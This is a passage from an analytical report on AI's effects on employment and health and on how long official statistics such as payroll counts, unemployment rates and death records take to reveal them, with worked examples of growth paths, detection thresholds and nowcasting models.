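The clearest sign of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

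To separate the effect of AI from a firm's other troubles, the economists compared occupations within the same firm. A bank cutting all its hiring because interest rates rose would not by itself produce the result. The result also held when they excluded technology companies. They could not rule out another cause that hurt young workers specifically in occupations exposed to AI, such as an earlier surge of graduates into computing.

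A *relative* fall of 16 percent can occur when fewer than 16 percent of jobs are lost. If employment fell by 6 percent in exposed occupations and grew by 12 percent in the others, the relative fall would be 16 percent, because 0.94 ÷ 1.12 is about 0.84. Some young people who would once have become programmers may also have found other work, which would make the net loss of jobs even smaller.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates whose college majors were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay, but both results can be right, because an occupation's pay can hold steady while graduates who can't get jobs in it earn less elsewhere. Results for initial employment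 can't show whether those graduates catch up later.

More recent evidence also suggests that the effect comes through hiring. In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The analysts projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward to the present. The trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

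The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend the analysts assumed. If they had assumed that white-collar employment would grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly, the gap after seven years would be almost a third smaller. The timing also suggests causes other than AI. The decline began less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and even that September only 3.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI. The analysts themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

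*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in California. It can detect dismissals quickly, but it could show no change if firms mainly stopped hiring graduates.

### Fast and slow forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the warning in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei argues that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did and can take over many kinds of mental work at once. A farm worker replaced by a tractor could move to a factory, but a claims clerk who retrained as a bookkeeper might find AI doing that job too. Amodei also expects developers to fix AI's remaining weaknesses quickly, leaving few tasks for displaced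 workers to move into.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slower work of reorganizing a business around those products. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and took about 40 years to redesign buildings, train workers and get most of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to move cautiously where mistakes can have serious consequences, as in medicine or law, however well a model scores on tests.

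Developments since then offer some support to both sides. AI capability has kept growing exponentially, and Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that continued, AI could more quickly overcome the obstacles Amodei expects it to. But METR found that models were weaker at open-ended work, which Kapoor said did not surprise him.

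Businesses have adopted AI faster than the history of electricity would suggest. If the share of US businesses using AI kept rising by about 0.7 percentage points a month, half would use it by late 2029. This projection doesn't show how many would have reorganized their work. Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, concludes that AI is so far changing work faster than it is changing employment.

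The early end of Amodei's range, May 2026, passed with nothing close to half of entry-level office jobs gone. White-collar employment had fallen by 700,000 since 2023, or about 2 percent, from all causes. The range ends in May 2030. If a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, half of them would be about 3.2 million, or 2 percent of all US payroll jobs. A loss of that size could happen by 2030 even if AI had no visible effect on total employment in 2026.

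### How quickly health could follow

AI could affect health through job loss, through people's use of chatbots and through better medical care. Only the first has a well-measured speed.

Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), linked Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records. They followed men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Mass layoffs make the comparison fairer because a worker dismissed alone may already have been ill. In the year after the layoff, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher.

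The effect on mortality may differ in size for job losses caused by AI. The Pennsylvania men lost well-paid jobs in declining industries, and those whose earnings fell most tended to have the largest increases in mortality. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie, in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), studied Swedish workplaces that closed in the late 1980s. They found that men's mortality rose by 44 percent over the first four years, but found no increase among women. Most of the evidence of AI's effects concerns graduates who fail to get a first job, and neither study covers them.

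Even if losing jobs to AI quickly and sharply raised workers' death rates, the effect could be hard to see in the national death count. Suppose AI displaced 160,000 workers whose normal death rate was 400 per 100,000 a year. About 640 would be expected to die in the next year anyway, and an increase of 50 to 100 percent would add 320 to 640 deaths. The United States records about 3.1 million deaths a year, so the total would rise by about 0.01 to 0.02 percent. To find the effect, researchers would have to link job records to death records, as Sullivan and von Wachter did.

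Chatbots could affect health much faster, because a company can change the model behind a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a day. As the previous section explained, nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how many users chatbots help or harm.

The medical benefits of AI will probably arrive at different speeds. Software that helps a doctor spot a tumor can help patients as soon as a clinic starts using it, while a drug designed with AI still has to go through years of trials. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, so frail patients in nursing homes may wait longest.

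### Three illustrative paths

To compare these speeds with the delays in official data, it helps to have a few simple paths for AI's effect on jobs. Each path here starts with an effect of 0.1 percent of US payroll jobs, or about 160,000. The effect is the number of jobs missing compared with an economy without AI, whether employers dismissed people or never hired them. It doubles every 24, 12 or 6 months:

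jobs missing after *t* months = 160,000 × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months.

| Path | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, doubling every 24 months | 160,000 (0.1%) | 226,000 (0.14%) | 320,000 (0.2%) | 453,000 (0.28%) | 905,000 (0.57%) |
| Medium, doubling every 12 months | 160,000 (0.1%) | 320,000 (0.2%) | 640,000 (0.4%) | 1.3 million (0.8%) | 5.1 million (3.2%) |
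| Fast, doubling every 6 months | 160,000 (0.1%) | 640,000 (0.4%) | 2.6 million (1.6%) | 10.2 million (6.4%) | Impossible (over 100%) |

These paths assume a starting value and doubling times that no study has measured. The starting value is plausible, since it is only about a tenth of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. But exponential growth can't last. On the fast path, AI would eliminate every job in the country within five years. Long before that, firms would run out of tasks that AI could do cheaply, or governments and customers would resist. So the paths are most useful for the first two or three years.

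The slow path is closest to the growth of AI use among businesses, which has been doubling about every 21 months. It also fits the weak effects found in the Yale and Danish studies and the argument that organizations change slowly.

The medium path is close to what executives expect. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. Adding a starting effect of 0.1 percent gives 0.8 percent, the same as the medium path after three years. But executives may be poor forecasters, and employees at the time expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

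AI capability and token sales have both been doubling in less than five months. This is some evidence for the fast path, but it is indirect because neither measures what happens to workers. Amodei's forecast falls between the medium and fast paths. If the effect were 0.1 percent in December 2026, it would have to double about every nine or ten months to reach 2 percent by May 2030.

AI's net effect on employment could also be zero or positive, as the nearly equal numbers of businesses reporting gains and losses suggest. In that case, a policy designed for any of the three paths would address a net job loss that didn't happen.

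## Working out how much happens before the data show it

If job losses from AI double every six months, a government that takes six months to respond faces twice the loss it set out to fix. Calculating that growth is easier than estimating how long officials need to tell a real loss from sampling error and then determine whether AI caused it.

### Growth during the delay

If *L* is the total response delay and *d* is the doubling time, both in months, then by the time the response takes effect the problem has grown by a factor of

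2^(*L* ÷ *d*).

The table applies this to the three illustrative paths from the previous section.

| Total response delay | Slow path (*d* = 24) | Medium path (*d* = 12) | Fast path (*d* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 22 months | 1.9 | 3.6 | 12.7 |

A government might respond in three months if a payment started automatically when the monthly job count fell below a set level. Nine months is more realistic if officials want to see several monthly figures and a legislature then has to pass a law. The April job figure is not benchmarked until 22 months later, so a government that insisted on the benchmarked figure would need at least that long.

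Each path starts with 160,000 missing jobs. After 22 months the number is about 300,000 on the slow path, 570,000 on the medium path and 2 million on the fast path. A program with places for 160,000 people would then cover about half of the missing jobs on the slow path and one in thirteen on the fast path.

Shortening the delay by one month reduces the effect at the time of the response by about 3 percent on the slow path, 6 percent on the medium path and 11 percent on the fast path. The reduction is the same whether the government publishes data faster or makes laws faster.

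By the same formula, a government's delay has to be shorter than *d* × log₂*F* to keep growth below a factor of *F*. Limiting growth to 25 percent allows a delay of 7.7 months on the slow path, 3.9 on the medium path and 1.9 on the fast path. The claims clerk's dismissal took 58 days, or 1.9 months, to reach the published job count, so on the fast path there would have been no time left to respond.

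If jobs disappear at a constant rate of *r* a month, a delay of *L* months adds *r* × *L* lost jobs. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 in the three and a half years after April 2023, from all causes, or about 17,000 a month. At that rate, a delay of 3 months adds 50,000 lost jobs, 9 months adds 150,000, and 22 months, the longest delay, adds 370,000, which increases the 700,000 total by only about half.

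Steady and accelerating job losses look alike at first. On the medium path, another 160,000 jobs are lost in the first year, or about 13,000 a month. An analyst who extended that rate for 22 more months would expect about 610,000 missing jobs in total, but the total on this path would be 1.1 million.

### How long a loss takes to stand out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the monthly change in payroll jobs to within about 122,000 jobs at its usual 90 percent confidence level. The standard error behind that range is 74,335 jobs, according to the bureau's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*.

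A loss smaller than 122,000 a month can still show up if it continues, because chance errors partly cancel over time. If the errors in different months are independent, the error in an average of *n* months shrinks with the square root of *n*. A steady loss of *s* jobs a month then stands out after about

*n* = (122,000 ÷ *s*)² months.

Halving the monthly loss therefore makes the wait four times as long.

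The household survey makes a new estimate of the number of unemployed people each month, so the error in the unemployment rate grows little with the length of the comparison. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* (2026), a change in the rate had to reach 0.21 percentage points over one month to be statistically significant, 0.25 over three months and 0.27 over six or nine. In a labor force of 171 million, 0.27 points is about 460,000 people.

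| Jobs lost each month | Months until the payroll count shows it | Jobs lost by then | Months until the unemployment rate shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 300,000 | 10 |
| 25,000 | 24 | 600,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 149 | 1.5 million | 48 |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that job growth would otherwise have been steady and that analysts know what it would have been. A loss that just reaches the threshold also has only an even chance of registering. The unemployment column assumes that every lost job adds one unemployed person. If half the workers found other jobs or stopped looking, detection would take about twice as long. The 149 months in the last row would not occur in practice, because the yearly benchmark would correct the survey estimate long before then.

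The same test applied to the three paths shows that a slower loss of jobs can grow larger before anyone notices it. The fast path stands out in the payroll count after about 11 months, when 570,000 jobs are missing. The medium path stands out after 28 months, when 810,000 are missing, and the slow path after almost six years, when 1.2 million are missing. The benchmark would help less here than it seems, because a complete count of jobs does not show how many there would have been without AI.

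Averaging also cannot remove errors that persist from month to month. If the monthly errors were independent, they would add up to more than about 420,000 jobs over twelve months in only one year in ten. According to BLS, four of the ten March benchmark revisions between 2016 and 2025 were larger than that. In the year to March 2025, the monthly estimates overstated job growth by an average of 72,000, enough to hide a steady loss of 50,000 jobs a month for the whole year.

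The newest figure is also the least precise. BLS puts the standard error at 81,687 jobs for the first estimate of a month's change and 72,680 for the second. Waiting a month therefore narrows the 90 percent range from about ±134,000 to ±120,000.

The rise in US unemployment during 2025 is an example of slow detection. In November 2025 the rate was 4.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* (2025) shows that it had risen by 0.24 percentage points in three months, less than the 0.28 needed for statistical significance, and by 0.32 points in six months, just above the 0.29 needed. The Bureau's factsheet (2026) on small movements in the unemployment rate lists only two significant one-month changes between January 2024 and March 2026, both in 2024, so no single month's change in 2025 was large enough to detect the rise.

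By October 2026 the unemployment rate had fallen back to 4.1 percent. A government that waited for a significant result and then spent nine months preparing a response would have delivered it after unemployment had fallen.

### Young workers and other small groups

The smaller the group, the larger a change in its unemployment rate has to be to count as statistically significant. In October 2026, the threshold for a one-month change was 0.25 percentage points for college graduates, 1.11 points for people without a high school diploma and 2.10 points for teenagers.

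The information industry has about 2.9 million payroll jobs. The standard error of its estimated one-month change is 9,237 jobs, so a change has to be about 15,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, to be distinguishable from sampling error. For all payroll jobs, the threshold is less than 0.1 percent. In the jobs report of November 6, 2026, BLS estimated that the industry had lost 33,000 jobs in three months, more than the 26,000 or so that sampling error could easily explain. But, as described earlier, benchmark revisions to this industry can be larger than that loss.

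Young workers in exposed occupations are even harder to track. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the monthly household survey to compare workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, both in the most exposed fifth of occupations and in all others. For November 2022 to June 2025, the smallest relative fall it could detect with 80 percent *power* was about 11 percent. This means the test would find a real fall of that size four times in five.

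Even that precision took 32 months of data. If precision improves with the square root of the number of months, it would take about 13 months of household data to detect a sudden relative fall of 16 percent, the size that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records. A fall of 10 percent would take about three years to detect, and one of 5 percent about thirteen years. These are probably underestimates, because they ignore the error in measuring employment before ChatGPT.

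A small relative fall in employment is also easy to misread as an absolute one. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one set of estimates in which employment of young people in exposed occupations barely changed (+0.2 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points). It fell relative to the three comparison groups because employment in those groups grew.

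The Decoder reports that Anthropic researchers used a method that could detect a rise of roughly one percentage point in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, and that they found none. They also found that the rate at which young people started jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent, but the result was barely significant. Hiring can change well before total employment does, because most people working in an occupation at any time were hired earlier.

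### The price of accepting weaker evidence

A government that accepts weaker evidence can act sooner, but it will act more often on losses that are not real. The table shows this tradeoff for a steady loss of 50,000 jobs a month. False alarms are the number of checks, out of 100 made when nothing has changed, in which chance alone would look like a loss.

| Confidence level | Months until the loss stands out | False alarms per 100 checks |
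|---|---|---|
| 68% | 3 | 16 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 |
| 90% | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 15 | 0.5 |

Requiring 95 percent confidence instead of 80 cuts false alarms by three-quarters but delays detection by five months. That delay lets an effect grow by another 16 percent on the slow path and 78 percent on the fast path.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often losses really occur. Suppose 10 of 100 checks are made during a real loss, just large enough to have an even chance of being detected at 90 percent confidence. The government would catch about five of the ten and have four or five false alarms among the other 90 checks. At 80 percent confidence, it would catch one or two more real losses but have nine false alarms in all. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. For example, an unnecessary month of extra training grants does less harm than an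 unnecessary ban.

Checking many groups at once creates false alarms too. The October 2026 table tests 33 labor-market measures for a change since the previous month. At 90 percent confidence, about three would show a significant change by chance even if nothing had changed, and five showed one. Those five included a jump in unemployment among people who had not finished high school and a fall among people who had finished high school but not gone to college. Someone looking only for bad news could have reported the jump and missed the fall.

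### Why losses can show up before gains

Even a real loss in the data may overstate the net effect, because new work can take longer to appear in the statistics. Suppose the dismissed claims clerk uses AI to start a business helping patients dispute medical bills. The payroll count reflects her dismissal within two months, but it excludes her own work for as long as the business is unincorporated. If she hires her first two employees in 2029, their jobs can't appear in the count before then.

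*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI makes existing products cheaper to produce, so firms need fewer paid hours for the same output. Firms can sell more at lower prices, but they need time to find customers and expand. AI also makes it easier to start new products. Founders do most of the early work themselves, and paid jobs come later.

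The economists simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency, spread over about seven years. Paid hours fell slightly, recovered, and ended above their starting level. They then asked what the statistics would show if hours lost at existing products appeared at once but hours in new activities appeared only after an average delay of one, two or three years.

| Average delay in recording new work | Deepest recorded fall in paid hours | Recorded return to the starting level |
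|---|---|---|
| None (true path) | 0.23% | Year 6.9 |
| 1 year | 0.60% | Year 7.7 |
| 2 years | 0.84% | Year 9.3 |
| 3 years | 0.99% | Year 11.7 |

If hours per job stayed the same, the true fall would equal about 370,000 US payroll jobs. With a three-year delay, the statistics would show a fall of about 1.6 million. An official reading them would think the loss was about four times its actual size, and would still see a loss almost five years after the real one had ended.

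When AI improves suddenly, by contrast, paid hours actually fall by 4.6 percent, and late recording barely changes that figure. But with a three-year delay, the recorded recovery comes in year 14 instead of year 3. Late recording is therefore little reason to doubt a large, abrupt loss, but more reason to doubt a small, gradual one or a claim that jobs have not come back.

Nobody has measured the delays in the simulation, but there is some evidence that payroll data miss a growing amount of work. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Most such businesses are part-time, and the counts do not show how many resulted even partly from AI. The recovery also depends on how people are assumed to respond to higher incomes. When the economists assumed a stronger preference for leisure,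 paid hours were still about half a percent below their starting level after 15 years.

The actual payroll survey can also be late in recording losses. When a firm stops reporting, BLS at first assumes that its employment followed the same trend as other firms in the sample, to offset the jobs at new firms that it cannot yet count. Early figures will tend to exaggerate the net loss, as in the model, if AI mainly lets existing firms cut staff, but may understate it if AI mainly drives firms out of business.

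Even if new jobs fully replaced the old ones, they might go to other people in other places. A 58-year-old clerk could lose their job and never work again even when the net loss was zero, so a policy meant to help displaced workers should look at gross job losses as well as net ones.

Esposito and Zhang compared 72 US industries from late 2022 to early 2026. At establishments that were already operating, industries whose work was more exposed to AI lost 1.1 percentage points more employment than average, with a standard error of 1.9 points. This is compatible with no effect, but it is also what the model predicts if AI's effects build up over seven years. The data count against a sudden improvement of the size simulated, which would have cut paid hours by 4.6 percent within a year.

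### Working out whether AI caused a loss

Once officials have established that jobs are disappearing, some will want to ask employers why, but employers may not identify the causes accurately. In the BLS mass-layoff survey described earlier, employers attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad, while later research tied about 76,000 a year to imports from China.

Part of the gap comes from the survey's coverage. According to the Congressional Research Service, it asked only about layoffs that led to at least 50 unemployment insurance claims. It missed smaller layoffs and jobs that disappeared because firms did not replace people who left.

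The rest comes from the limits of what an employer can know. For example, a furniture factory might lose orders to Chinese imports and dismiss 80 workers. Because it has not moved any work abroad, it would report weak demand. The sawmill that supplied it might then dismiss 60 people and report the loss of a customer. Both employers would be answering truthfully, but the survey would attribute none of the 140 job losses to work moved abroad. The later researchers instead compared changes in employment across industries with changes in imports, which could capture the factory's job losses whatever reason the factory gave.

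AI could lead to a similar undercount, but multiplying AI-attributed layoffs by seven, the approximate ratio between the two China figures, would not correct for it, because those figures cover different causes and kinds of job loss. Employers may also misstate AI's role. Outside observers suspected that some companies that cited AI for layoffs in 2025 were hiding slow sales or earlier overhiring, while the Congressional Research Service notes that proposals to tax AI give firms a reason to play it down. A policy that depended on employers' answers would give them more reasons to distort those answers.

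Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that labor shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. If a hospital can't find enough billing clerks and buys AI software to fill the gap, the data will show AI use rising as the number of clerks falls, even though the shortage came first.

Researchers have to rule out other explanations for a loss of jobs one at a time, which takes longer than detecting the loss. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes affecting whole firms, the decline they found in young workers' employment became statistically visible only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The economist Lee Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy. By the measure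 Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, occupations exposed to AI were no more sensitive to interest rates than others, but that did not rule out a role for monetary policy.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that measuring AI's effect requires data on where firms adopt AI, how it changes what workers do, and employment by occupation. The Census Bureau updates its figures on AI adoption every two weeks, but official occupational estimates take years to reflect a change fully. An official finding about what caused a job loss can therefore come years after the first signs of the loss. Governments can pay unemployment benefits without such a finding, since workers need the money whatever caused their dismissal, but a limit on AI use is much harder to justify without it.

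### Which data arrive in time

The table below counts data as "in time" if the effect has less than doubled by the time they appear. It assumes that AI's effects on inequality, deaths and mental health would grow at the same three speeds as its effect on jobs, which nobody has established. For yearly figures, the delay runs from the middle of the year they cover.

The table ignores the time needed to distinguish the effect from chance variation, except in the second row. This matters most for deaths, because the count of all deaths is quick and nearly complete, but an increase among 160,000 displaced workers would be far too small to detect in it.

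| Data | Months until available | Slow path | Medium path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment:** monthly payroll count | 2 | In time (1.1×) | In time (1.1×) | In time (1.3×) |
| **Employment:** payroll count, once the loss stands out | 70, 29 or 12, by path | Late (7.6×) | Late (5.3×) | Late (4.0×) |
| **Employment:** jobs by occupation, first partial sign | 22 | In time (1.9×) | Late (3.6×) | Late (12.7×) |
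| **Inequality:** labor's share of income | 3½ | In time (1.1×) | In time (1.2×) | In time (1.5×) |
| **Inequality:** Census household income | 14½ | In time (1.5×) | Late (2.3×) | Late (5.3×) |
| **Inequality:** CBO income after federal taxes | 42 | Late (3.4×) | Late (11×) | Late (128×) |
| **Mortality:** all deaths, 99% complete | 3 | In time (1.1×) | In time (1.2×) | In time (1.4×) |
| **Mortality:** suicides, 97.5% complete | 6 | In time (1.2×) | In time (1.4×) | Borderline (2.0×) |
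| **Mental health:** emergency visits, for officials with access | Under 1 | In time (1.0×) | In time (1.1×) | In time (1.1×) |
| **Mental health:** National Health Interview Survey | 11 | In time (1.4×) | In time (1.9×) | Late (3.6×) |

If a government then took three months to decide on and deliver a response, the occupational data would be too late even on the slow path, and the health survey would be too late on the medium path. On the fast path, only the monthly payroll count and the emergency-department records would leave time to act before the effect doubled.

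## Estimating the present before the official figure

Analysts can shorten the publishing delay with a nowcast. Some nowcasts scale up a partial count to allow for records that haven't arrived yet. Others estimate a late series from related data that come out sooner. Both depend on past patterns continuing, and AI could change some of those patterns.

### Correcting for missing records

To correct an incomplete count, an analyst takes three steps:

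1. Use past years to find the usual completeness at a given age, such as 13 weeks after death.
2. Wait until the deaths of interest reach that age, and count the records received.
3. Divide the count by the usual completeness.

At the 37.8 percent completeness of US overdose records from 2015 after 13 weeks, 378 records would imply 378 ÷ 0.378, or 1,000 deaths.

Suppose coroners then start reporting faster without the analyst knowing, and completeness at 13 weeks rises to 45 percent. Another 1,000 people die in the next period, and 450 records arrive in time. The analyst still divides by 0.378 and gets 1,190, a false rise of 19 percent. Slower reporting can also hide a real rise. If completeness fell to 31.5 percent, 1,200 deaths would produce 378 records, and the estimate would again be 1,000.

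Larger counts would not reduce the 19 percent error, although they would reduce chance error as a percentage of the estimate. If each record had the same independent chance of arriving by week 13, the chance error in an estimate of 1,000 deaths would typically be about 41.

The correction is most sensitive to changes in completeness soon after the deaths. If completeness at four weeks rose unnoticed from the 3.0 percent that Cisewski and colleagues found for overdoses to 4.0 percent, the estimate would be a third too high. At 26 weeks, the same one-point rise would make the estimate only about 1 percent too high.

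### The US model for overdoses and suicides

During the pandemic, NCHS built a more elaborate version of this correction, a two-stage model described in *Early Provisional Estimates of Drug Overdose, Suicide, and Transportation-related Deaths* (Rossen, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2021). The first stage used deaths from 2018 and 2019 to estimate completeness for each state and each number of weeks since death. The second weighted each record by one divided by completeness, so a record from a state with 20 percent completeness counted as five deaths.

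In the second stage, they fitted a model to the weighted counts that drew on neighboring states and adjacent weeks. This kept a few late records in a small state from causing large swings, but it could also flatten a real local spike. They left out the four most recent weeks because their weights were too unstable, and they excluded Connecticut and North Carolina.

Reporting had been speeding up for years, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how much faster it had become since 2019. They tested these assumptions by using the records available on May 10, 2020 to estimate weekly deaths from mid-December to early April, then comparing the estimates with the much more complete counts of November 22.

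| Assumed change in reporting speed | Overdoses, average error | Overdoses, latest week tested | Suicides, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10.9% | +62.8% | +2.1% |
| Moderately faster | +0.3% | +26.6% | −1.1% |
| Much faster | −9.5% | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| Different in each state | −4.0% | +12.1% | +1.8% |

The average error of 0.3 percent is misleading. Assuming moderately faster reporting, the model underestimated overdose deaths by about 6 percent in early January and overestimated them by 27 percent in the latest week. Errors of that size would have made deaths appear to rise by about a third in three months, even if the true number had not changed.

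Letting the assumption differ by state gave the smallest typical weekly error for overdoses. But Rossen and colleagues chose the best assumption for each state using the same deaths they used to measure accuracy. An official in May 2020 could not have known which assumptions would work best, so the real-time error would probably have been larger.

In the NCHS report *Early Model-based Provisional Estimates of Drug Overdose, Suicide, and Transportation-related Deaths*, Rossen, Hedegaard and colleagues warn that these estimates are "highly uncertain" and not nationally representative. The true reporting delays become clear only when the data are final.

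NCHS uses a simpler correction for its monthly overdose release. It multiplies each count by a factor based on the month and the share of death records still pending investigation, according to CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*. For example, the factor is about 1.1 for a count that is usually 90 percent complete. The pending share helps because a buildup of unresolved cases is an early sign that overdose records are running late.

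In February 2022 NCHS shortened the lag of this release from six months to four, after finding that doing so changed national estimates by less than 0.2 percent. But a single month has little effect on a twelve-month total, so this is weak evidence that the method would detect a sudden change. CDC also warns that some states currently have unusually long delays that the correction may not fully account for, and that an apparent decline can't be confirmed until the final data arrive.

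AI could make these corrections inaccurate by speeding up the paperwork. If NCHS started using software that coded overdose death certificates within days, a correction based on the previous year's delays would show a false jump in overdose deaths that month.

### Estimating a late series from earlier ones

BEA publishes its first estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after each quarter ends. Many monthly series on spending, production and trade come out before then. Economists use three main methods to turn them into an earlier estimate of GDP growth.

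A *bridge equation* links a quarterly figure to the average of a monthly one:

*y* = *a* + *b* × *x*

Here *y* could be quarterly growth in consumer spending and *x* the average monthly growth in retail sales during that quarter. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from past quarters and forecasts any month that is still missing. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1.5, and retail sales grew by 0.4 percent in July and 0.2 percent in August. If the forecast for September is 0.3 percent, the average is 0.3 percent and the estimate for consumer spending is 0.65 percent. If the actual September figure is 0.6 percent, the estimate rises to 0.8 percent.

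*Mixed-frequency regression* uses the monthly or weekly figures directly, without averaging them first:

*y* = *a* + *b* × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The newest figure is *x*₁, and the weights add up to 1. Instead of estimating a separate weight for each week, the analyst uses a simple rule, such as counting each week half as much as the week after it. Recent unemployment claims can then influence the estimate more than claims from two months ago. The analyst doesn't have to forecast the missing weeks, but needs a new equation for each stage of the quarter because the available data change.

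A *dynamic factor model* can combine dozens of series. It assumes that they rise and fall together because of a common influence, or *factor*, that nobody observes directly:

*x*ᵢ,ₜ = *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *e*ᵢ,ₜ

*f*ₜ = *φf*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

In the first equation, series *i* in month *t* equals the factor *f* multiplied by that series' usual sensitivity to it, *λ*, plus movement specific to that series, *e*. In the second, the factor equals part of its value from the previous month plus a new shock, *u*.

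A procedure called the *Kalman filter* updates the estimate of the factor whenever new data come out:

updated *f* = predicted *f* + *K* × (*x* − *λ* × predicted *f*)

The part in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the published figure and the one the model predicted. *K* determines how much of the surprise to believe:

*K* = *λP* ÷ (*λ*²*P* + *R*)

*P* is the uncertainty in the prediction, and *R* is the amount of noise in the series, both measured as variances. Suppose *λ*, *P* and *R* are all 1, and a series comes in 2 units above its prediction. Then *K* is 0.5, so the factor rises by 1. If *R* were 3, *K* would be 0.25 and the factor would rise by only 0.5. When a series has no new figure, the filter skips it. The model then converts the factor into an estimate of GDP growth, using the past relationship between the two.

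The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's nowcast is a dynamic factor model, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta combines several methods. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow*, its model uses a factor only to fill in monthly figures that have not come out yet. It then estimates 13 components of GDP using bridge equations and other techniques, and adds them up in much the same way as BEA does. The Atlanta Fed updates the result six or seven times a month and never adjusts it by judgment.

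### How accurate nowcasts have been

From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, the final estimates from the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model missed BEA's first figure for annualized GDP growth by an average of 0.77 percentage points. The root mean square error was 1.17 points. The Atlanta Fed finds no compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters.

Results since then have varied. The table also includes an estimate of unemployment and a forecast of the benchmark revision to the job count.

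| Figure | Estimate beforehand | First official figure | Latest official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, fourth quarter of 2025 | Atlanta Fed 3.0%; New York Fed 2.7% a month earlier | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 | Atlanta Fed about 3.2% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Unemployment rate, September 2025 | Chicago Fed about 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Benchmark revision, March 2026 | Probably a small increase | −79,000 jobs | Final due February 2027 |

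Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026) reports the Atlanta Fed's last estimate for the end of 2025, and Newsquawk's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast (Q4)* (2026) reports the New York Fed's. The Atlanta Fed missed by 1.6 points, twice its usual error. Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) attributes the miss to a fall in government spending that the models had not predicted at all. The federal shutdown had covered six weeks of that quarter. Forecasts from betting markets and surveys of experts were also far too high, so human judgment did not fix the problem.

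BEA also revised the official figure. It cut its first estimate from 1.4 to 0.5 percent, and a chart in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows 0.2 percent after later revisions. GDPNow's estimate was 2.8 points off that last figure.

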